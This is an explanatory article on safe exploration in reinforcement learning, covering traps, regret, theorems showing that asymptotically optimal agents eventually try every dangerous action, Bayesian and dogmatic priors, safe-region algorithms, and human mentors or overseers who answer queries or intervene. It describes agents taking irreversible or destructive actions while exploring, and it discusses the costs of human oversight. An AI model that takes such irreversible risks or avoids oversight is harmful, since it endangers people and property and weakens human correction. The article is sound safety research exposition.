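# Safe Exploration and Human Help: How Learning Agents Can Avoid Irreversible Mistakes

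## What is safe exploration, and what makes a mistake irreversible?

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing harm that nobody can repair. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent must try some actions before it knows what they will do. A bad try in a video game loses points, but a robot on a staircase or a program with write access to a company's files may not get a second try. A person can supply the missing knowledge by answering the agent's questions before it acts, or by watching it and stepping in.

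### Learning from reward

A robot that learns to vacuum the upper floor of a house with an open staircase is an example of a learning agent. Its state consists of its position, its battery charge and which patches of floor are still dirty. At each step it chooses an action, which is to move forward, back, left or right. The action leads to a new state, with some randomness because wheels slip, and yields a reward, say 1 point if the robot spent the step cleaning and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule.

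Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on where the robot is and what it does now, not on how it got there. A robot that knew all the probabilities and rewards could compute a best policy before moving. A learning robot lacks this information and finds out what an action does by taking it.

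An agent that always repeats whatever has worked best so far tends to settle on the first tolerable routine. A cleaning robot, for example, may clean the same two rooms forever because it never tried the door to the third. So an agent must sometimes explore, which means taking actions of unknown value to learn about them.

### How standard methods pick an untried action

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. With a small probability, written ε, the agent picks an action at random; the rest of the time it takes the action with the best estimated value. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot is cleaning along the top stair, where one of its four moves takes it over the edge. A random choice is as likely to pick that move as a harmless one, so each step has a 2.5% chance (0.1 × ¼) of a random move down the stairs. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%.

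*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) explores through optimism rather than random actions. The agent starts with a deliberately false model in which any action it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every step. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it. The policy either yields a high reward in reality too or leads the agent to something unknown, from which it learns. After trying an action a set number of times, the agent replaces the optimistic entry with the observed frequencies of the action's results. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

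The robot therefore starts out rating the step over the edge as one of the best moves in the house. One fall may not be enough to change that rating, since the required number of trials grows at least with the cube of the number of states, so the robot would have to get back upstairs and fall again. A designer could add a penalty of minus 1,000 points for falling, but a robot that starts without knowledge of the rewards discovers the penalty by falling.

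### Regret and traps

To say how costly such learning is, theorists use regret: how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, summed over time. In the version of Auer, Jaksch and Ortner (2008), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, the regret after T steps is

T · ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where ρ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the agent in fact collected. Some regret is unavoidable, because a learner makes mistakes. What theorists ask is that regret be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like the square root of T, the robot has lost 100 points after 10,000 steps (1% of the total on offer) and 1,000 points after a million steps (0.1%). The mistakes of the early days fade into the average.

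Now suppose the robot cleans perfectly for 50 steps and then falls, with nobody at home to pick it up. It gets no reward from then on, so its regret after T steps is T − 50. After a million steps it has missed almost all the available reward, and its regret keeps growing. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it. In the paper's two-state example, action *a* gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it in the first state. Action *b* leads to the second state, where every action gives a reward of 0 forever.

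Kosoy also gives a test for single actions. V⁰(s) is the best long-run average reward available from state s, and Q⁰(s, a) is the best that remains available after taking action a there. If Q⁰(s, a) equals V⁰(s), the action may waste time but does not lower the best achievable long-run average. If Q⁰(s, a) is lower, the action has caused a loss of long-run reward that no later behaviour can recover. Here, "irreversible mistake" and "catastrophe" both mean an action of this second kind. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) express the same idea in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* when they observe that excellent driving after a crash does not make up for the crash.

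This definition excludes many steps that can't be undone, because it counts only losses of long-run reward. Using up a dust bag is irreversible but harmless, since the robot can still clean the house as well as before. The definition can also exclude real damage. If the reward counts only clean floor, a robot can smash an heirloom vase without losing any long-run reward, so smashing it doesn't count as a mistake. Researchers usually treat that as a separate problem, a badly chosen reward. Work on safe exploration mostly takes the reward as given and asks how the agent can learn without ruining its chances of earning it.

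Whether a mistake is irreversible also depends on who is around. The robot cannot climb the stairs, but its owner can carry it up.

### How theory assumed the danger away

Most of the classical guarantees for reinforcement learning hold only where there are no traps. Auer and colleagues express this assumption through the diameter of an MDP, D, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. If D is finite, the agent can get from every state to every other, and the MDP is called communicating. Their algorithm UCRL2 has a regret of at most about D · S · √(A · T) over T steps, leaving out logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. The bound grows with D because an exploratory action may carry the agent into a bad part of the MDP, and getting back takes up to about D steps, so one such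 excursion loses at most about D points. If the robot cannot climb stairs, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The term "ergodic" has two meanings in this literature. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an MDP ergodic if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Auer and colleagues call such an MDP "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for the stricter case in which every policy eventually visits every state. An MDP that is ergodic in either sense has no traps. Moldovan and Abbeel write that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that authors present the condition as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again by itself.

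Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a start state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value, and they concede that no algorithm without prior knowledge can be expected to guess the right one. They therefore score each policy by what it earns from the worst starting state. In a house with a fatal staircase, that state is the foot of the stairs, so the agent only has to meet a very low standard. They add that their results are mainly of interest where the agent can get from any state to any other.

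Later theory has loosened the assumption without dropping it. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) deals with problems that include states the agent may never be able to reach, which makes the diameter infinite. Its algorithm, TUCRL, has a regret bound that depends only on the diameter of the part where the agent can move about freely. But the bound covers only "weakly communicating" MDPs, in which the agent leaves any states outside that part for good, so it still cannot get stuck. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) keeps the full assumption that the MDP is communicating.

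Resets also make mistakes recoverable. In episodic learning, the agent makes separate attempts and returns to the start after each one. In a standard textbook exercise, an agent walks along a cliff, and if it falls, it loses 100 points and goes back to the beginning of the path. Falling is then a penalty like any other. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind, if they are meant for a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Some theorists leave out the physical reset and instead compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent actually reaches. Plaut and colleagues note that, by this measure, an agent that has already ruined everything counts as a success, because no policy could do better from its current state.

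These assumptions are reasonable for games and simulators, where reinforcement learning has had much of its success. Kosoy's objection concerns spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where a simulation may leave out an important detail and the first real failure may be irreversible. Without some assumption of this kind, an agent that relies only on its own trials cannot guarantee that it will avoid traps. In robotics, a reset often requires a person to walk over and put the machine back. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes this labour in its model. A robot in a state it cannot leave can call for a human through a special action, or the environment can trigger the call when it detects such a state.

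### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration, which already had a sizable literature, as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper groups these problems by cause. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or have the right one but find it impractical to check often. In safe exploration, the objective is right, and the harm comes from what the agent does not yet know. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.

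Amodei and colleagues noted that exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy and R-max make no attempt to avoid danger. They suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since an agent that follows one bad plan over many steps can do more damage than one that acts at random. They also thought the problem should be tractable, because a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify dangerous actions. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

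Engineers at the time mostly hard-coded responses to known dangers. For example, a helicopter that came too close to the ground would abandon its learned policy and climb. Amodei and colleagues judged that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubted that anyone could list every danger for an agent running a power grid. They considered several alternatives, including learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, and staying within a region from which recovery is possible. The last alternative was to check risky actions with a human, but they saw several problems with it. The agent may explore too often for people to keep up, or too fast for them to judge. It also needs to know which of its actions are risky and have something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which is easy for a vacuum cleaner but hard for a helicopter.

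### Asking and stepping in

An agent can check with a human in two ways. In the first, the agent decides when it needs help and queries a mentor, a person or trusted system that can tell it what to do. In the second, an overseer watches the agent and intervenes without waiting for a request, by blocking its action, replacing it with another, or taking over the controls. Roboticists call the first arrangement robot-gated and the second human-gated, after whoever decides when to transfer control.

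The difference matters because it determines who has to notice the danger. The robot on the landing calls its owner only if its own calculations mark the next move as doubtful. The hard cases are out-of-distribution ones, which are unlike anything the robot has met or been taught about. An example is a long rug that hangs over the top stair, which the sensors register as more floor. Amodei and colleagues warned that learned systems are often confidently wrong in such cases, and a robot that is confident in its next move does not call for help. An overseer may see at once what the robot has missed, but has to be watching at that moment and react before the wheels leave the edge. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object that human-gated methods require continuous watching, which is impractical when a few people supervise many robots, and that people find it hard to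 judge when a robot needs help.

Some systems combine requests for help from the robot with takeovers by the human. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot that learns to request help when a human expert would have stepped in, so the expert can stop watching. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, still lists requests and takeovers as separate methods, each with its own balance of coverage, safety and expert effort.

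Both arrangements take human time and attention, which is called the oversight cost. Letting the agent do more on its own reduces this cost but lets more mistakes go uncaught. Suppose the robot calls its owner whenever it estimates that the risk of a fall on the next move is above 1 in 1,000. Raising the threshold to 1 in 100 spares the owner many calls, but the robot now makes moves on its own at up to ten times the previous risk limit, and the true risk may be higher if its estimates are wrong. Similarly, an overseer who reads a book and looks up every ten seconds saves attention but may miss a mistake.

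A robot that asks its mentor before every move and follows the answer performs exactly as well as the mentor but saves the mentor no work. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of queries to grow sublinearly over time. The agent then comes to perform about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

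## Why can no agent guarantee safe exploration by itself?

No learning agent can be sure of telling, from its own trials alone, which untried actions are irreversible mistakes. If it could, nobody would have to answer its questions or watch it. The simplest proof uses an example with only two doors.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the cleaning robot starts in a hallway with two closed doors. One leads to rooms that it can clean forever, earning 1 point a step. The other opens onto the cellar stairs, and at the bottom the robot earns nothing and cannot get back. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The robot has to open a door to reach the rooms, but because the doors look the same, the first one it tries may trap it in the cellar.

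Suppose the hallway has two possible versions, one with the good rooms on the left and one with them on the right. The robot observes the same things in both until it goes through a door, so it must pick the left door with the same probability p in both. If it chooses wrong, it loses 1 point at each of the T steps. Its expected regret is therefore (1 − p) · T if the good rooms are on the left and p · T if they are on the right. These add up to T, so whatever p is, regret is at least T/2 in one of the versions and grows in proportion to time there. A robot that always goes left has no regret in one version and a regret of T in the other, while a robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of T/2 in both. Learning better afterwards does not help, because no reward is available behind the wrong door.

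The robot could also stay in the hallway, but there it earns nothing and loses T points in either house. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this option more closely. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which always yields 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which yields at most 1 but can cause an unlimited loss. The agent knows that the policy works on familiar inputs and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. If every input is at distance T from the familiar ones, committing might earn 1 every time, or it might earn 1 − L · T, and both possibilities are consistent with what the agent knows.

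Suppose L = 1, T = 1,000, and the two possibilities are equally likely. An agent that never commits misses 1,000 points if committing was good, so it loses 500 on average. An agent that commits even once loses 999 points on that step if committing was bad, or 499.5 on average. Regret again grows in proportion to T. Abstaining keeps the agent safe but gives it no information, since it sees only the reward of the action it took. As with the two doors, the agent can learn whether committing is good only by committing, which may ruin it.

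### A lower standard

Regret counts everything the agent has lost since the start. A weaker requirement is that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two definitions of this requirement. The environment can be more general than an MDP: it may respond to the entire history of actions, observations and rewards, and may never return to an earlier state, but its behaviour must be computable. The paper covers deterministic environments, and later work extends the definitions to environments with computable probabilities.

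Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the reward at each step counts for 90% as much as the reward one step earlier. The value V^π(h) of a policy π after a history h is the weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from then on, so it also lies between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve after h.

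A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap V* − V^π shrinks to zero over time with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. For example, if two slot machines pay out with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, a strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better machine must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only has to choose it in a share of steps that approaches 1.

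Asymptotically optimal agents exist in theory. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal one for the usual kind of discounting and proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then found a strongly optimal agent that chooses at random when to explore. Randomness helps because the agent can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring falls to zero, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. No computer could run this agent over the full class of environments, though approximations work in small ones.

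Because V* starts from the agent's actual history, both definitions count an agent in a trap as a success. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this flaw themselves and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. The standard is so low that even an agent that kills itself on the first step and receives 0 reward forever after is asymptotically optimal, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

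### The agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this hope is mistaken. They assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, and they call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but it can't receive it almost all the time forever. The cleaning robot's house satisfies the assumption if the robot has to stop and recharge at regular intervals. Without the assumption, an agent that was already earning the maximum could stop exploring, since nothing could be better.

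The core of the proof is the Try Everything lemma. If a program can carry out a plan and can recognise a kind of situation that recurs forever, then with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow the plan for m steps from that kind of situation infinitely many times, for any number m.

To see why, let the plan be "drive forward" for a single step and the situation "at the top of the stairs". Suppose the robot drives over the edge twice, its owner carries it back up both times, and from then on it keeps returning to the top of the stairs forever but never drives forward there again. Let μ be the real house, and let ν be a house that behaves exactly like μ until the robot drives over the edge a third time, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If a program can simulate μ, a program can also simulate ν, so the agent's guarantee has to hold in ν too.

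Since the third attempt never comes, the robot observes the same things with the same probabilities in both houses and behaves the same way in both. By the No Heaven assumption, its value in μ eventually stays below 1 by some margin, and so does its value in ν. But in ν, driving forward at the top of the stairs is the best policy and has value 1. The robot returns there infinitely often, and at every visit its value is at least that margin below the best value. So the robot is not asymptotically optimal in ν, which contradicts the guarantee.

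For longer plans, Cohen and colleagues argue by induction. If the agent follows the first m − 1 steps of a plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step short of completing the plan, and the same argument then applies to the last step. The agent doesn't have to think that a third fall is likely to bring a reward, because the guarantee covers every computable environment, including ν, and no observation so far contradicts ν.

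### From trying everything to destruction

Cohen and colleagues call an event "accessible infinitely often" if some plan, started from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, has at least a fixed probability ε of causing it within k steps. By the lemma, the agent follows this plan infinitely many times. Each separate attempt has at most a 1 − ε chance of avoiding the event, so the chance of avoiding it through n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

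Cohen and colleagues prove that in an environment that satisfies No Heaven, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or stops being accessible to it, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated". They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents, which requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive share of all steps, so it does not imply that a weakly optimal agent will try a danger that it meets more and more rarely.

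Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The proof works for any event that the agent keeps getting the opportunity to cause, such as smashing a vase or injuring a child.

They also ran simplified versions of three asymptotically optimal agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that fell into one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Over 20 simulated runs, the three agents explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee, an agent from the same paper that leaves exploration to a mentor, avoided them. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but it doesn't estimate the risk in an environment with fewer traps, because traps were so common and the agents planned only six steps ahead.

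### What "incapacitated" covers

The definition of "incapacitated" covers more than a crippled machine. An event has become inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the owner puts a gate across the stairs, the fall becomes inaccessible and the theorem holds, but the robot still cleans as well as before. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself.

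They argue that a capable agent in the open world, such as a person or an autopilot, is in a different position because almost anything useful can also do harm. Their example is mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient can misuse even a pen. An agent whose actions could never lead to its own destruction would therefore have lost most of its abilities. This is plausible for an agent that nobody protects, but it is an argument from experience and not part of the proof.

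Cohen also discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took "incapacitated" to mean that destruction has become physically impossible. Shah thought this so unlikely that destruction was the outcome to expect. The formal definition is looser, because it would also count a danger as inaccessible if the chance of triggering it shrank steadily towards zero, since no fixed ε would then apply.

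### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent can also give up the guarantee and act on probabilities instead. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities as it observes, and always follows the policy with the highest expected value. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent explores at first and later stops for good.

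At each step the agent chooses between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9, so the current step has 10% of the weight in the value and all later steps have 90%.

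An agent that never explores has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 the action pays at once and continues to pay, which gives a value of 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of exploring is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on.

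Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. All the later starting steps together had a prior probability of only 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the probability of "never" rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Even if action 1 paid immediately and forever in all the remaining cases, another try would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

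This is less than 0.5, so the agent does not try again. Waiting does not change this decision, because action 0 gives no information about action 1, and the chance that action 1 will ever produce a reward stays at about 1%.

The same bound shows that a failure at step 9 instead of step 100 would also have ended exploration. A more patient agent takes longer to stop exploring, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 99 would still stop it.

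If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 150, the agent keeps collecting 0.5 a step and never finds out. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, but it avoids losing reward on tries that will almost certainly fail. A failed try here loses only one step's reward. If it instead ended all reward forever, the value of trying action 1 would be only the probability that the action already gives reward. That probability is 1/4 at step 0 and never quite reaches 1/2 however long the agent waits, so the agent would never try action 1.

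### Caution depends on the prior

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Hutter in 2000, which gives some prior probability to every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it eventually stops exploring. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends this result to any prior that rules nothing out. It shows that maximising expected reward leads to too little exploration for asymptotic optimality, so any bias in the prior remains. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's behaviour reasonable, given their own theorem.

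In the LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai asked why one shouldn't just aim for Bayesian optimality. Cohen replied that almost any policy is optimal under some prior, so one can infer little from Bayesian optimality alone about how much an agent will explore or learn. A Bayesian agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than an agent that must try everything, but it may still take too many risks or learn too little.

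*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring. For any computable policy π, the paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once it departs from π. An agent that follows π sees what it would see in a normal environment, so nothing it observes weakens its belief that departing would be disastrous. Suppose values range from 0 to 1 and the dogmatic environment has 91% of the weight. Departing from π is then worth at most about 0.09, so the agent will stick to π as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from π.

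In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 point for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. It follows π, which gets every third bit right, so it earns a third of the points, although guessing at random would earn about half. A prior can also make doing nothing almost the best available policy. Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to say which priors are natural. They also mention an important exception for ergodic MDPs, where exploration is safe because every mistake is recoverable. In these environments, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal whatever its prior.

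### Should a designer want the guarantee?

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is a reason to avoid exploration only if one wants asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter doubted that anyone should, because an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap where the best policy is easy to find. They also noted that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that adds bursts of exploration to Bayesian planning, has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Lattimore and Hutter had already conceded that people usually care about how an agent behaves fairly soon, not in the limit, and had suggested looking for a weaker criterion.

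Cohen and colleagues illustrate the point with a childhood memory. One of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have jumped, but few people would say he failed to learn by not jumping.

The theorem is therefore best read as an argument against this particular goal. Heaven or Hell rules out a guarantee of low regret, and the theorem adds that even this more modest goal is enough to ruin an agent. The strongest standard Cohen and colleagues know of that a safe agent could meet in general environments is matching some benchmark, such as a mentor's performance.

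### How much does prior knowledge help?

The proof of the Try Everything lemma works only if the agent has to allow for very odd worlds, such as one where the third fall down the stairs brings maximum reward forever. One commenter on Cohen's post objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can act well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that people can only be pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty leave the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

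The objection does limit the theorem. If a designer can restrict the agent to houses in which a fall is never rewarded, the imaginary house ν is excluded, and the proof no longer shows that the robot will go over the edge. Shah made the related point that an agent with a good model of the world can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing terrible will happen. Shah does this with food, unsure whether a new dish will taste good but quite sure that it is not poisonous. The theorem does not rule out this form of safe exploration.

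Knowing a single number in advance can reduce how much an agent needs to explore. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves a lower bound using two nearly identical MDPs, each with two states and two actions. An algorithm without prior knowledge has to explore for a long time to do well in one of them, but loses reward in the other by doing so. An agent given the "bias span", roughly how much more total reward it can collect from the best starting state than from the worst, can stop exploring sooner. The bound concerns lost reward, not survival, but the agent again cannot tell two environments apart without risking reward.

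But Heaven or Hell requires no strange physics, only two ordinary houses, one with the cellar on the left and one with the cellar on the right. A robot may know everything about gravity and stairs and still not know which door to open. General knowledge of the world is therefore not enough. The robot needs information about this particular choice, such as a floor plan, and it cannot get this by trying the doors. Similarly, Shah's confidence about food presumably rests mostly on what other people have already found out.

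Plaut and colleagues classify earlier work by how it avoids the Heaven or Hell problem. Most of it, including the classical guarantees, assumes that every error is recoverable. A smaller part gives the agent enough knowledge in advance, such as a list of catastrophic actions or a policy that is certain to be safe. The rest lets the agent ask for help, which works only if it asks often enough. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents use some of each approach. For years they keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not", until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

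## How far can an agent get without a human to ask?

An agent with no human to ask must learn about danger some other way. Designers have given agents a map, a safe place to start, a reset after every attempt, recordings of earlier mistakes, or a harmless way to do nothing. Any of these lets an agent learn a good deal without making an irreversible mistake, as long as the assumption behind it holds.

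### Going only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel took their idea from how people learn to handle risky machines. A beginner with a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground, sets it down, and for a long time stays low enough that switching off the motor does no damage. Formally, the agent starts from a home state, and someone recalls it at a random moment. A policy is δ-safe if the agent has a return plan that then brings it home with probability at least δ. The agent calculates this probability from its prior belief about places it has not yet visited, and updates that belief as it sees more.

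The robot needs a single return plan that works in every situation it considers possible. Suppose it knows that one of two corridors leads back to its charger and the other to the cellar, but not which is which. The trip is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists, because the robot would have to guess which corridor to take on its return. Putting certain places off limits is not enough either. One trip past the top stair may be an acceptable risk, but a thousand trips make a fall almost certain, so safety depends on the whole policy.

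Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute and never overstates the chance of return. The agent first computes the best return plan from every state, then looks for the most informative policy that keeps the estimated chance of return at δ or above. In one of their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Moving east would reveal a lot, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The true risk is 20%, but the estimate under the stricter condition is 40%. The agent therefore avoids the east when δ = 1 and goes there only if δ is low enough.

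They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars for 15,000 steps. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map by only 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 with δ = 0.98, 12,660 with δ = 0.90 and 35,975 with δ = 0.70. Some caution helped the rover learn more, but with δ = 1 it could not explore safely.

The weak point is the rover's prior belief about the terrain. A camera in orbit had already measured this terrain to within about a quarter of a metre, so the rover could judge slopes it had not reached. But its belief covered only heights, so it could not account for soft sand on a gentle slope. The rover would calculate a high chance of return just before sinking into the sand.

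### Expanding a safe region step by step

Without a map, an agent can still work outwards from what it knows if similar actions have similar results. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a machine or a treatment when some settings do harm. It needs at least one setting known to be safe, a safety threshold h, and a limit L on how fast the safety measure can change from one setting to another. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the test results. This statistical model predicts a value for every setting, with a margin of error, based on the results at similar settings.

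Suppose the cleaning robot has to learn how fast it can approach the stairs before it brakes. The safety measure is the gap between the robot and the edge once it has stopped, and the gap must be at least 5 cm. Each extra centimetre per second shrinks the gap by at most 2 cm, so L = 2. The owner knows that 10 cm/s is safe. After several test runs at that speed, the model predicts a gap of 20 cm with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. If SafeOpt allows for two standard deviations, the lower bound on the gap is 17 cm. It then adds a higher speed x to the safe set if

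17 − 2 · (x − 10) ≥ 5,

which holds up to 16 cm/s. The robot has never driven that fast, but even if the gap shrinks as quickly as L allows, 5 cm will remain. Suppose tests at 16 cm/s then give a lower bound of 9 cm. This certifies speeds up to 18 cm/s. If the lower bound there is 6 cm, the limit rises by only another 0.5 cm/s, so progress slows as the robot nears the threshold.

SafeOpt tests only settings in the safe set. Among those that could either enlarge the set or turn out to be the best, it picks the one with the widest margin of error. Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests a setting below the threshold and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. They tested it on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad electrode settings are often painful. A standard algorithm with no safety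 rule soon chose settings below the threshold. SafeOpt rarely did, and still covered a large part of the reachable settings.

The guarantee fails if L is too small. If the floor is polished and the wheels start to slide at 15 cm/s, the gap shrinks suddenly, and the robot goes over the edge at a speed the rule certified as safe. SafeOpt also cannot cross a dangerous range to reach a better setting on the far side. With two identical doors, it cannot start, because there are no small steps between them.

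A technician can try a machine setting and then abandon it, but a robot has to travel to each place and back out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds a safe-return condition to SafeOpt. The resulting algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if the state meets the safety threshold, the robot can reach it from the safe set, and the robot can get back through other safe states. On a simulated 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 iterations. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. With that condition but no safety threshold, it drove over the rim of a crater.

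SafeMDP requires the robot to know exactly where each action leads, leaving only the safety of its moves uncertain. The Mars simulation was also less strict than the theorem, because settings that guarantee safety over a whole run make the rover very conservative. Turchetta and colleagues instead limited the risk of each iteration separately, as Moldovan and Abbeel had done. Small risks add up under this approach, so if each of 100 iterations carried an independent 2% risk, the rover would have only a 13% chance of surviving all of them.

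Later versions of SafeOpt handle several safety limits at once, or limits that change over time. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) addresses the problem for systems that move partly at random, which SafeMDP excludes.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Other work gives the agent a complete policy that is safe but not very good, and lets it look for improvements. The usual model is a constrained MDP, in which each step has a safety cost as well as a reward. The agent tries to maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost per episode below a limit τ.

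Earlier algorithms for this problem learned well but broke the limit along the way, with a total violation that grew like the square root of the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed how to avoid this if the agent knows a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below τ. Suppose a fall down the stairs costs 1 and ends the episode, the limit is 0.01, and the robot's old cleaning routine has an expected cost of 0.002. The robot runs the old routine and collects data until a pessimistic estimate of the routine's cost falls below 0.006, halfway between c⁰ and τ. From then on it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. The optimistic reward estimates lead the robot to try new things, while the pessimistic cost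 estimates exclude policies it knows too little about.

With high probability, the algorithm never breaks the limit, and its regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. The leading term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/(τ − c⁰). If the old routine had a cost of 0.006 instead of 0.002, the slack τ − c⁰ would be half as large and the leading term would double.

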